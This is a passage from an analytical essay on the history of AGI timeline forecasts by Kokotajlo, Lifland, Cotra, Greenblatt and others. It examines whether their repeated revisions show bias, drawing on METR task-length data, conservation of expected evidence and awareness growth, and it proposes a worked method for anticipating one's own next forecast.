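The rest of the revision came mostly from surprise. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 performed well above his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 beat the expectations he had formed after seeing them. He had also thought AI systems could handle tasks about four times longer than those on METR's suite if the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas, but he now put the ratio at around 20.

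One reader pointed out that extending the latest METR trend would move up the date when AI can do month-long tasks by only about six months, while Greenblatt's median for full automation had moved up by about two years. Greenblatt replied that he now also expected AI to speed up its own development more, and the trend to start accelerating sooner. So the new measurements explain only part of his revision, and the rest came from how he interpreted them.

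### Fifteen forecasters on one chart

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) puts histories like these side by side. A second version, FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), names the 15 series. They cover 13 people, the Metaculus crowd and FutureSearch, a forecasting company. The people include the four above, Benjamin Todd, and the AI company leaders Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis.

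Most of these forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier in both 2023 and 2024. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a date moved it earlier.

Anyone who expected each period's direction to continue into the next would have been wrong both times. That counts against steady one-way drift, although two cases are very few. Counting each forecaster separately adds little evidence, because they all follow the same news.

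The chart's author acknowledges its limits. Forecasters define AGI differently, and the chart includes anyone whose definition was close to AI that does most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, which covers both a "superhuman coder" and the automation of 99% of remote jobs. The author also guessed some of the ranges around the medians and rounded the date of every forecast to one of four, so the chart can show at most three revisions per person. Lifland changed his median four times between January 2024 and April 2025, but the chart shows these changes as one step. A revision from January 2026 may also appear under late 2025, which matters for the claim that forecasts changed direction at about that time.

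### What changed in the April 2026 update

The AI Futures Project explains its revisions in unusual detail. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

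Some of the causes were news. Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend on METR's tasks. METR had also introduced a new version of its task suite, which measured the progress of existing models better and showed a faster trend than the old one. Both men lowered their estimates of how long task lengths take to double, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. They based this partly on the new models and the new suite, and partly on further analysis of data they already had. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder from an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years to the same rate on one-year tasks, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

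*We need Git for AI Timelines* (2026), a post on LessWrong, attributes about half of Kokotajlo's 18-month move to the lower requirement. We can check this with a simplified calculation. If the original wait was 47 months at 5.5 months per doubling, it contained about 8.5 doublings. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), and the remaining doublings now take four months each. The new wait is about 28 months, which gives the spring of 2028, close to the published date. But the share of the move due to each change depends on which we apply first.

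| Order of the changes | Due to the faster doubling time | Due to the lower requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time first | 12.8 months | 6.3 months |
| Requirement first | 10.4 months | 8.7 months |

The lower requirement therefore accounts for between a third and 45% of the move. The true share is probably smaller, because AI speeds up its own development in the project's model, so the last doublings take less time than the early ones. Lifland's case also suggests a smaller share, since he moved about as far even though the update reports no lower requirement for him. By the same arithmetic, his shorter doubling time accounts for about 13 months of his move.

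Still, the lower requirement is the hardest part of the revision to assess. According to the LessWrong post, the figure behind *AI 2027* started at six months, rose to three years, and then fell to one year. Each of these changes can move the date by many months, and it isn't possible to tell from METR's data which figure is right.

### A new method and a new condition in August

The August 2026 update moved both men's dates slightly earlier, although the methods behind them changed a lot. The AI Futures Project added two methods to the one based on task length. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

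Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, and he gave it a doubling time of five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which he took as a reason for slightly more confidence.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods. They admit that they may have leaned towards figures that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose the parameters before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he set his own uplift figures.

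The August forecasts also concern a different question. They assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, whereas the project's earlier documents implied an allowance for government action and other delays, though some members had already ignored such delays in practice. Suppose a forecaster gave a 50% chance of AGI by some date, after allowing for a 10% chance that regulation would delay it past that date. If she were asked to assume no such regulation, her forecast would rise to about 56%, even though she had learned nothing new about AI.

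### Could anyone have predicted the next revision?

We can test for momentum in the two long histories by counting how often a revision went in the same direction as the previous one. The count starts with Kokotajlo's forecast of November 2020 and Lifland's of 2021, ends in April 2026, and leaves out Lifland's shift from "2035" to "January 2035". Three of Kokotajlo's five pairs of successive revisions match in direction, as do five of Lifland's seven. If each pair were equally likely to match or not, eight or more matches out of 12 would happen 19% of the time. Adding August's small moves brings the total to ten matches out of 14, and ten or more would happen 9% of the time.

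This may be a sign of momentum, but the two men work together and share a model, so there are fewer than 12 independent pairs. The dates are also medians, which can drift even when the forecaster makes no mistake.

Fixed-year probabilities would be better, but these histories contain very few:

| Forecaster | Deadline | Probabilities | Same milestone throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2040 | 30%, 40% | Roughly |
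| Cotra | 2036 | 15%, 35% | No, she lowered the bar |
| Greenblatt | Start of 2029 | 25%, 15%, 26% | Yes |

The four revisions average +8 points with a t-statistic of 1.2, which is consistent with no drift. Only Greenblatt's two revisions compare forecasts of exactly the same milestone, and they nearly cancel each other out.

Another check is to compare forecasters' revisions with what they said beforehand. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while his model gave December 2028. He chose the later date partly because he suspected that the model contained mistakes. In July, he moved his AGI date two years later, partly because of corrections to the model. He had foreseen the direction of the correction but perhaps had not allowed enough for it. One case can't show a habit of allowing too little, especially since new evidence about programmers arrived at the same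 time.

Greenblatt's second surprise is similar. By his own account, he raised his expectations after the first strong models and still underestimated the next one. Doing this repeatedly would suggest underreaction. But he also explains why his dates should often move earlier. He expected AI progress to accelerate at some point. Even if the acceleration had begun exactly on his median date for it, his timelines would have shortened, because his overall dates are late mainly because of a few possible long delays. An ordinary result rules out some of those delays and moves his dates earlier, so a run of earlier dates needn't mean he is updating badly.

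In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project predicted how the spread of its forecasts would change. It expected to be more certain after a year of new data, or else "we're messing something up", though it thought its uncertainty could easily rise if AGI came to look further away. If it published the spread with each forecast, readers could run the test that compares movement with the reduction in variance. The FutureSearch author came closest to predicting a revision, writing in April 2026 that they felt able to tell which way the next one would go. But the post didn't name the direction, so the prediction can't be scored.

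### Why they changed direction together

Real news is the simplest explanation for the forecast revisions in early 2026. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) traces them to coding agents that became useful in late 2025. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October and "some powerful alien tool" two months later. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, counted five developments that pointed to earlier AGI and one to later AGI. He moved his own forecast about a year earlier, which he thought was typical of people who follow AI closely.

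Paul Christiano's 2021 timelines, which predate the excitement about AI, can also be compared with events. In March 2026 he wrote that the world was "around the 90th percentile" of those timelines. Judging from the context, he probably meant the fast end, which would mean he had given progress this fast only about a one-in-ten chance.

But the news doesn't fully explain why so many people in 2025 first moved their forecasts later. Wiblin notes that GPT-5 was on trend even though it disappointed the public. Epoch AI's index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, began rising faster in September 2024 and kept up that pace. Someone who watched only that index would have had little reason to move their forecast later and then earlier again. The passage of time explains part of the 2025 moves, particularly for people whose forecast dates were close. Overreaction to the disappointing launch probably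 explains some of the rest.

The forecasters also rely on the same few measurements, and Cotra, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project all cite METR's results. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra explains how noisy these had become. METR estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the estimate was too high, it skewed all their forecasts in the same direction. Cotra also had other evidence, because Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours.

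Forecasters also influence one another directly. Kokotajlo revised his forecast in February 2025 because of an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic, and again that August after talking to Greenblatt. In August 2026 he still partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied that uplift minus one doubled every 3.6 months, but he used five months because both men thought growth was slower. With his other figures unchanged, the longer doubling time delays the predicted arrival of the automated coder by about six months.

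This could be reasonable learning, since Anthropic's employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. Herding should also keep narrowing the gap between forecasters. The gap between Lifland and Kokotajlo shrank from 31 years in 2021 to three in April 2025, almost entirely because Lifland changed his forecast, and was about four a year later. Influence may therefore explain part of Lifland's long move towards earlier dates, but since 2025 the two forecasts have mostly moved in parallel, as we would expect from shared evidence and a shared model.

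### Forecasts that nobody published

People tend to publish a forecast when they have changed their minds. The chart of 15 forecasters includes only people with at least two forecasts, and its finding for early 2026 covers only those who revised. It leaves out people who looked at the same evidence and kept their dates.

This can distort even a sound forecaster's record. Suppose she reviews her mean date every quarter, with an 80% chance of no news, which moves the date three months later, and a 20% chance of good news, which moves it a year earlier. The expected change is zero. But if she publishes only after good news, an average of four quiet quarters will have passed since her last announcement, so her latest published date will be, on average, a year earlier than her current one.

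Publication also lags behind changes in forecasts. In January 2026 Wiblin released a video explaining why people had moved their AGI dates later, when many of them were already moving their dates earlier. A reader who dated the first change by the video's release would have placed it months too late.

A forecaster can also revise a view without changing the number. In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she decided that 10% was about right again. The time that had passed by then should alone have lowered the figure to just under 9%. Her forecast for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year changed far more, from 24 hours to over 100.

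Histories put together afterwards have further problems. Lifland had to turn old remarks into medians and could no longer remember some of his reasons. His history of Kokotajlo's forecasts dates Kokotajlo's move to OpenAI to early 2022 in one entry and late 2022 in the next, so the circumstances in which Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2027 are unclear. In early 2026, several newspapers compared the year that *AI 2027* had treated as most likely with a new median, which made the forecasters' change of mind look bigger than it was.

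Recording forecasts in advance avoids most of the problems of relying on memory. Planned Obsolescence recounts that Cotra entered her predictions for 2025 in the AI Digest survey on 13 December 2024. The survey's organisers later added the results.

### Version control for forecasts

*We need Git for AI Timelines* proposes something similar for AGI dates. Git is a system that programmers use to record every change to their code, along with who made it and why. Each forecaster would keep a file with a full probability distribution for an agreed milestone and briefly explain every change. The post criticizes Kokotajlo for giving only one reason for cutting his required task length, that Opus 4.6 had impressed him, without saying when or how it had.

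The post also argues that quarterly updates are too slow, since Anthropic announced its Mythos model five days after the April update. This argument is less convincing because the post calculates that task lengths were doubling every 34 to 45 days from only two models, and the task length for the second is a guess. More frequent updates would show which event prompted each change, but they would add little independent evidence about AGI.

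A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the proposal would add to the project's existing work by bringing many forecasters into one place and making smaller, more frequent updates. The project could make more frequent updates on its own website, but the member was wary of committing to extra work.

Version control wouldn't remove the bias towards publishing changes, because a Git log gets a new entry only when someone changes the file. Forecasters would also have to confirm their dates on a fixed schedule, even when nothing had changed. Quarterly updates record unchanged forecasts better than an open-ended log does, provided they come out on time, and the August one was late.

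Saving the forecasting model along with each forecast would help most. Anyone could then run new data through the old model to see how far the data alone would have moved the date, and attribute the rest of the shift to changes in the model, its parameters or the milestone. The AI Futures Project already lets visitors to its website set their own parameters, so it would only need to keep each old version running.

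## Whether forecasters should correct for their own past drift

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his median date for AGI from 2060 to 2031. He might reasonably have suspected that his forecasts were always too late, and corrected for this by moving the date a few years earlier. But by November he had moved it later, to 2035, so by his own later view the correction would have been a mistake.

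The argument for an extra correction runs roughly as follows:

1. My past revisions have gone in the same direction.
2. They had a common cause, such as slowness to absorb news.
3. That cause is still at work.
4. So my next revision will, on average, go the same way, and I should make it now.

The last step follows from conservation of expected evidence, provided the forecaster trusts her future self. The premises are harder to establish.

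### How much a run of revisions is worth

Forecast revisions can go in the same direction for different reasons. Cotra's move to 2040 came partly from setting a lower threshold for transformative AI and partly from fixing an error about hardware prices. Neither change is a reason to expect another move towards earlier dates.

Forecasts can also move later just because time has passed without AGI, which can look like a bias. One forecaster expected in 2015 that AGI would arrive in about ten years, and later moved the date from 2025 to about 2030. As an exercise, they extrapolated by making each revision half the size of the last, and predicted that they would say 2032.5 in 2029 and 2033.75 in 2032. Those revisions converge on 2035, so anyone who believed the extrapolation should have moved most of the way there at once. But the original revision was poor evidence of a bias, because at least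 five years had passed since 2015. If the chance of AGI arriving each year is constant, the expected wait stays at ten years, so five years without AGI would have moved the date to 2030 anyway. The same method would have moved Lifland's date earlier and this forecaster's later, and straight lines through the Metaculus dates failed within two years.

Even a genuine run of revisions in the same direction is limited evidence that a forecaster is slow to absorb news. Suppose she has raised her probability of AGI by 2035 three times, by five points each time, from 20% to 35%. If she absorbs news promptly and is equally likely to move up or down, three revisions will all go the same way 25% of the time. If she is slow, and successive revisions have a correlation of 0.5, this will happen about 46% of the time, assuming the revisions are normally distributed. The run is therefore about 1.8 times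 as likely if she is slow. If she initially thought there was a 30% chance that she was slow, she should now raise that to about 44%.

A slow forecaster of this kind should expect further rises of 2.5 points, 1.25 points and so on, which add up to five points. Since there is only a 44% chance that she is slow, the right correction is about two points, from 35% to 37%. If the correlation were 0.2, as Dovern and colleagues found for individual growth forecasts, the correction would be about half a point. To justify a much larger correction, she would need to know what caused the earlier revisions.

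### What repeated surprises imply about AGI

Lifland discussed this problem with a reader in July 2022, in the comments on his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*. His forecasting misses on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks had led him to move his median date for AGI from about 2060 to about 2050, and his median date for AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033.

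The reader thought Lifland should go further. He argued that all the forecasts had missed in the same direction, so human-level AI would probably come sooner than expected too. Lifland replied that a few data points shouldn't count for that much. An earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions had found weak evidence of the opposite error. MATH and MMLU seemed more relevant to AGI than the average Metaculus question, but he didn't think they strongly outweighed that evidence.

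Later events supported the reader's view. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, well before even Lifland's revised date, and his AGI date kept moving earlier for almost three more years. Still, Lifland's objection was sound given what they knew at the time. Both misses came from the same burst of progress in language models, and AI can pass a benchmark early without getting much closer to AGI. He also admitted that he had no clear model for turning a surprising score into a new AGI date and was adjusting by intuition.

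The reader also suggested relying less on detailed reasoning about AI and more on how long other big technical challenges had taken. A rough set of such cases gave a median of about 35 years, or 2057, which was later than Lifland's existing forecast. The reader would then have moved the 2057 date earlier because machine learning was advancing quickly, but didn't say by how much. So a forecaster who distrusts her own reasoning won't necessarily arrive at an earlier date.

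The retrospective contains a better case for correction, from forecasts of COVID-19 rather than AI. Lifland repeatedly underestimated later waves because he relied on a simple model of herd immunity that made too little allowance for reinfection, vaccine escape and more transmissible variants. He lost 212 points on one Metaculus question about when American deaths would pass one million. This error had an identifiable cause that would have persisted as long as he used the model. The remedy was to replace the model, and he thought studying past pandemics would have helped.

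Cotra found a similar cause for her low forecast of METR's time horizon at the end of 2026. She explains on Planned Obsolescence that she used a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles twice a year. That would take it from about five hours to 20, and she raised her forecast to 24 because progress might be speeding up. The doubling time since 2024 implied about 43 hours, and the pace in 2025 alone implied 54. She took the faster trend seriously when she made the forecast, but didn't calculate what it implied.

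She concluded that the previous year would have been a better guide than the previous seven. If she adopts that rule and also raises her forecast because her past ones were too low, she will correct the same error twice. One year of data is also noisy, so an unusually fast year would make her next forecast too high.

### Events that people already expect

Some forecasters can anticipate revising their forecasts because they know how they will feel. *Predictable updating about AI risk*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), describes people who accept in the abstract that AI will improve quickly, but are still frightened when a new system comes out that is about as good as they expected.

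In his main example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". The table shows the probability of an AI catastrophe that this person would give after seeing GPT-6, and the probability they give today, while GPT-6 is still an abstraction.

| | Chance | Catastrophe, judged on seeing GPT-6 | Catastrophe, judged today |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 is scary smart | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6 isn't | 20% | 10% | 10% |
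| Overall | | 42% | 18% |

The overall figures are averages weighted by the 80% and 20%. This person says 18% today but should expect to say 42% on average once GPT-6 is out. They would also accept bad bets. Suppose a ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe. Today they think it would be worth $20 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, so they agree to sell it for $30 in that case. If GPT-6 does turn out that way, they will have to sell for $30 a ticket they then think is worth $50.

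Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Those figures imply that if he saw such AI, he would put the danger at only about 8%. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

All these numbers concern risk rather than arrival dates, but the same reasoning applies to dates. A forecaster might be 80% sure that AI will run a month-long software project by next year, and suspect that seeing it happen would raise her probability of AGI by 2035 from 30% to 45%. For her current 30% to be consistent with that, her probability would have to fall to -30% if it didn't happen, which is impossible. Either her 30% is too low or she is wrong about how she would react.

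A steady rise in worry about AGI, however, is weaker evidence of error than a steady rise in the probability of early AGI. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace in which a passenger on a riverboat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill her. Her risk of death is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile downstream. She will probably see no sign, and her risk will then rise to 10%, though she will still expect to survive. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely and probably safe should expect to grow somewhat more worried as it approaches, even if she has been right about its date all along.

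Briggs's exceptions to Reflection apply here too, since a forecaster shouldn't defer to future feelings she expects to be distorted. Carlsmith gives the example of a phobia of flying. On AI, though, he mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more. He adds that he should also extend this trust if he later finds advanced AI less frightening than he expected.

There is more reason to be wary with AGI dates, because people in the card experiments overreacted to weak evidence, and a product launch is often weak evidence. A forecaster would do better to predict her view a few months after a launch than her view that evening.

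### Thinking that nobody has done yet

Conservation of expected evidence assumes someone who has already worked out everything her beliefs and evidence imply. Real forecasters haven't, so they can change their minds just by thinking. In Redwood Research's spring 2026 post, Greenblatt mentions that he had moved his dates moderately later over the previous week after thinking about them a bit. He could not have known the direction of that change beforehand.

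Carlsmith jokes about someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰ and, a second later, one in 10⁴⁰. Taken literally, her first answer implied a less than one-in-a-billion chance that she would ever give the second. But neither number came from a worked-out set of beliefs, so the change isn't a serious failure of reasoning. He reports that his own worry about AI varies from day to day, and Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once.

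Daily swings of this kind would be very strange in an ideal forecaster. If her forecast is 20%, it has at most a two-in-three chance of ever reaching 30%, and from 30% it has at most a seven-in-eight chance of returning to 20%. Ten such round trips therefore have a probability of less than 0.5%. A person who notices her forecast going back and forth should probably average the estimates she makes in different moods before she publishes a number.

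Yudkowsky has described a more systematic kind of unfinished thinking, in which he learns more about a subject, changes his mind, and realises he could have predicted that almost any specific fact would move him the same way. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* raises the concern that this violates conservation of expected evidence. It does if he would have moved the same way whatever he learned. The most likely explanation is that his first opinion was too vague to include things he already knew in general, and the details made him take them into account. A forecaster can get some of the benefit of those details by imagining several specific ways the next few years might go.

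Forecasters also misjudge what their evidence means. The gains from reasoning models in late 2024 could have been the start of a long trend. Analysts then realised that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from letting the models think for longer, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. There weren't enough chips to increase thinking time by that much again, so analysts came to expect slower progress even though the models' scores hadn't changed.

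### Possibilities that nobody has considered

Bayesian updating rules out possibilities and keeps the existing relationships among the rest, as Aronowitz explains in *The Problem of New Theories*. It has no obvious way to add a possibility the forecaster had never considered. Philosophers call such an addition awareness growth. Pettigrew (2022) writes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that philosophers have a well-developed account of learning from evidence but no satisfactory one for awareness growth.

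When a forecaster thinks of a new possibility, one proposal is to give it some probability and scale down the old ones by the same factor. Suppose she gives 30% to AGI by 2035, through the routes she has thought of, and 70% to its not arriving by then. She then thinks of another route, in which AI speeds up its own development, and gives it 10%. The old 30% and 70% shrink to 27% and 63%, and her total for AGI by 2035 rises to 37%. If she had instead thought of a new obstacle and given that 10%, the total would have fallen to 27%. She still has to decide what probability to give the new possibility, because the proposal covers only how to adjust the old ones.

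Steele and Stefánsson (2021) point out in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people apparently learn which situations are likely to produce new ideas, even though each idea comes as a surprise. AGI forecasting is surely one of those situations. Forecasters would be sensible to leave room for ideas that nobody has had, but this mostly makes a forecast less certain without indicating which way it should move. Before 2022, Lifland had moved his date later to allow for "unknown unknowns", and his next revisions moved it earlier.

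For a related reason, *Update more slowly* recommends taking time over surprising evidence. Someone who quickly shifts probability among the explanations she already has assumes that one of them is right.

### When a foreseeable revision is a fault

A forecaster who knows that people like her tend to be late may still know much more about her own case. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Abram Demski (2019) argues for applying the rule to the details of one's reasoning and being wary of broad categories. When he is awake, he can look around and check that he isn't dreaming. In dreams he occasionally feels sure he is awake, but he hardly ever manages to do the check properly. Someone who considered only the category of people who feel sure they are awake would wrongly distrust the check.

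"People who have moved their AGI dates earlier three times" is also a broad category. It includes forecasters who ignored the news, fixed a spreadsheet or changed their definition of AGI. A forecaster who knows which of these she did should take that into account.

A biased forecaster may find a flattering excuse for every past revision. Demski suggests looking for a check that the bias can't easily affect. For example, someone who badly wants 8 + 8 to be 12 can still add the numbers and get 16. For AGI forecasters, the closest equivalent is their scores on short-term AI questions, although these scores don't measure how much a benchmark matters for AGI.

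A forecaster is at fault for a foreseeable revision if she could already tell which way it would go and could easily have made it sooner. Carlsmith could have divided 5% by 65% in 2021, and Cotra could have extended the faster trend. Leaving probability on dates that have already passed is the same kind of mistake.

Other revisions happen because forecasters haven't fully thought through what they already know. Greenblatt underestimated how well AI would do on programming tasks that are easy to check. He had missed that easy checking helps in two ways, by making it easier for companies to train AI on these tasks and by letting the AI keep testing and correcting its own work. He could have worked this out sooner, but until he did, he had no reason to expect that it would make his dates earlier.

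A forecaster who finds an error should correct all of it at once. Carlsmith warns against updating only partway to stay consistent with an old number, since the old number may have been wrong. He suspects that embarrassment and group loyalty hold people back more than respect for their earlier probabilities does.

### Writing down the next forecast

A forecaster can check for foreseeable revisions before they happen. The check works for probabilities by a fixed year, because medians needn't average out.

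1. Fix a definition of AGI, a deadline and a date for the next forecast.
2. List a few things that could happen before then, including nothing much, with probabilities that add up to 100%.
3. For each one, imagine it in some detail and write down the forecast you would give a few months after seeing it.
4. Average those forecasts, work out their spread, and compare the average with your present forecast.

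Suppose she gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance today and will forecast again in six months:

| Progress over the next six months | Chance | Forecast she would then give |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than the trend | 25% | 45% |
| On trend | 55% | 34% |
| Slower than the trend | 20% | 20% |

Her expected next forecast is 34%, four points above today's 30%, with a standard deviation of about eight points. Most of the gap comes from the middle row, where she would raise her forecast after seeing the progress she already thinks is most likely. That could be reasonable if ordinary progress ruled out a serious slowdown. But to justify 30% today, she would then have to drop to almost 0% after six slow months, and she says she would drop only to 20%.

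If she finds that her present forecast is out of date, she should move it to 34%. If she decides that she would be overreacting to ordinary progress, she should keep her present forecast and lower the 34% in the table. If neither explains the gap, she should move part of the way to 34%, depending on how much she trusts her future judgment.

A forecaster can also check the spread of her expected revisions. If news about whether AGI will arrive by 2035 comes in evenly over nine years, a forecaster at 30% should expect a typical six-month revision of about 11 points, so a spread of eight points is plausible. A spread of one point would mean she expected to learn almost nothing in half a year, or did not plan to update on what she learned.

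Six months later, she should compare her new forecast with the one she expected. If her forecasts came out six points higher than expected on average, with a spread of eight points, four rounds would be too few to tell a bias from luck. Ten rounds would probably be enough, but they would take five years. She could find out sooner by doing the same with AI questions that close within a few months.
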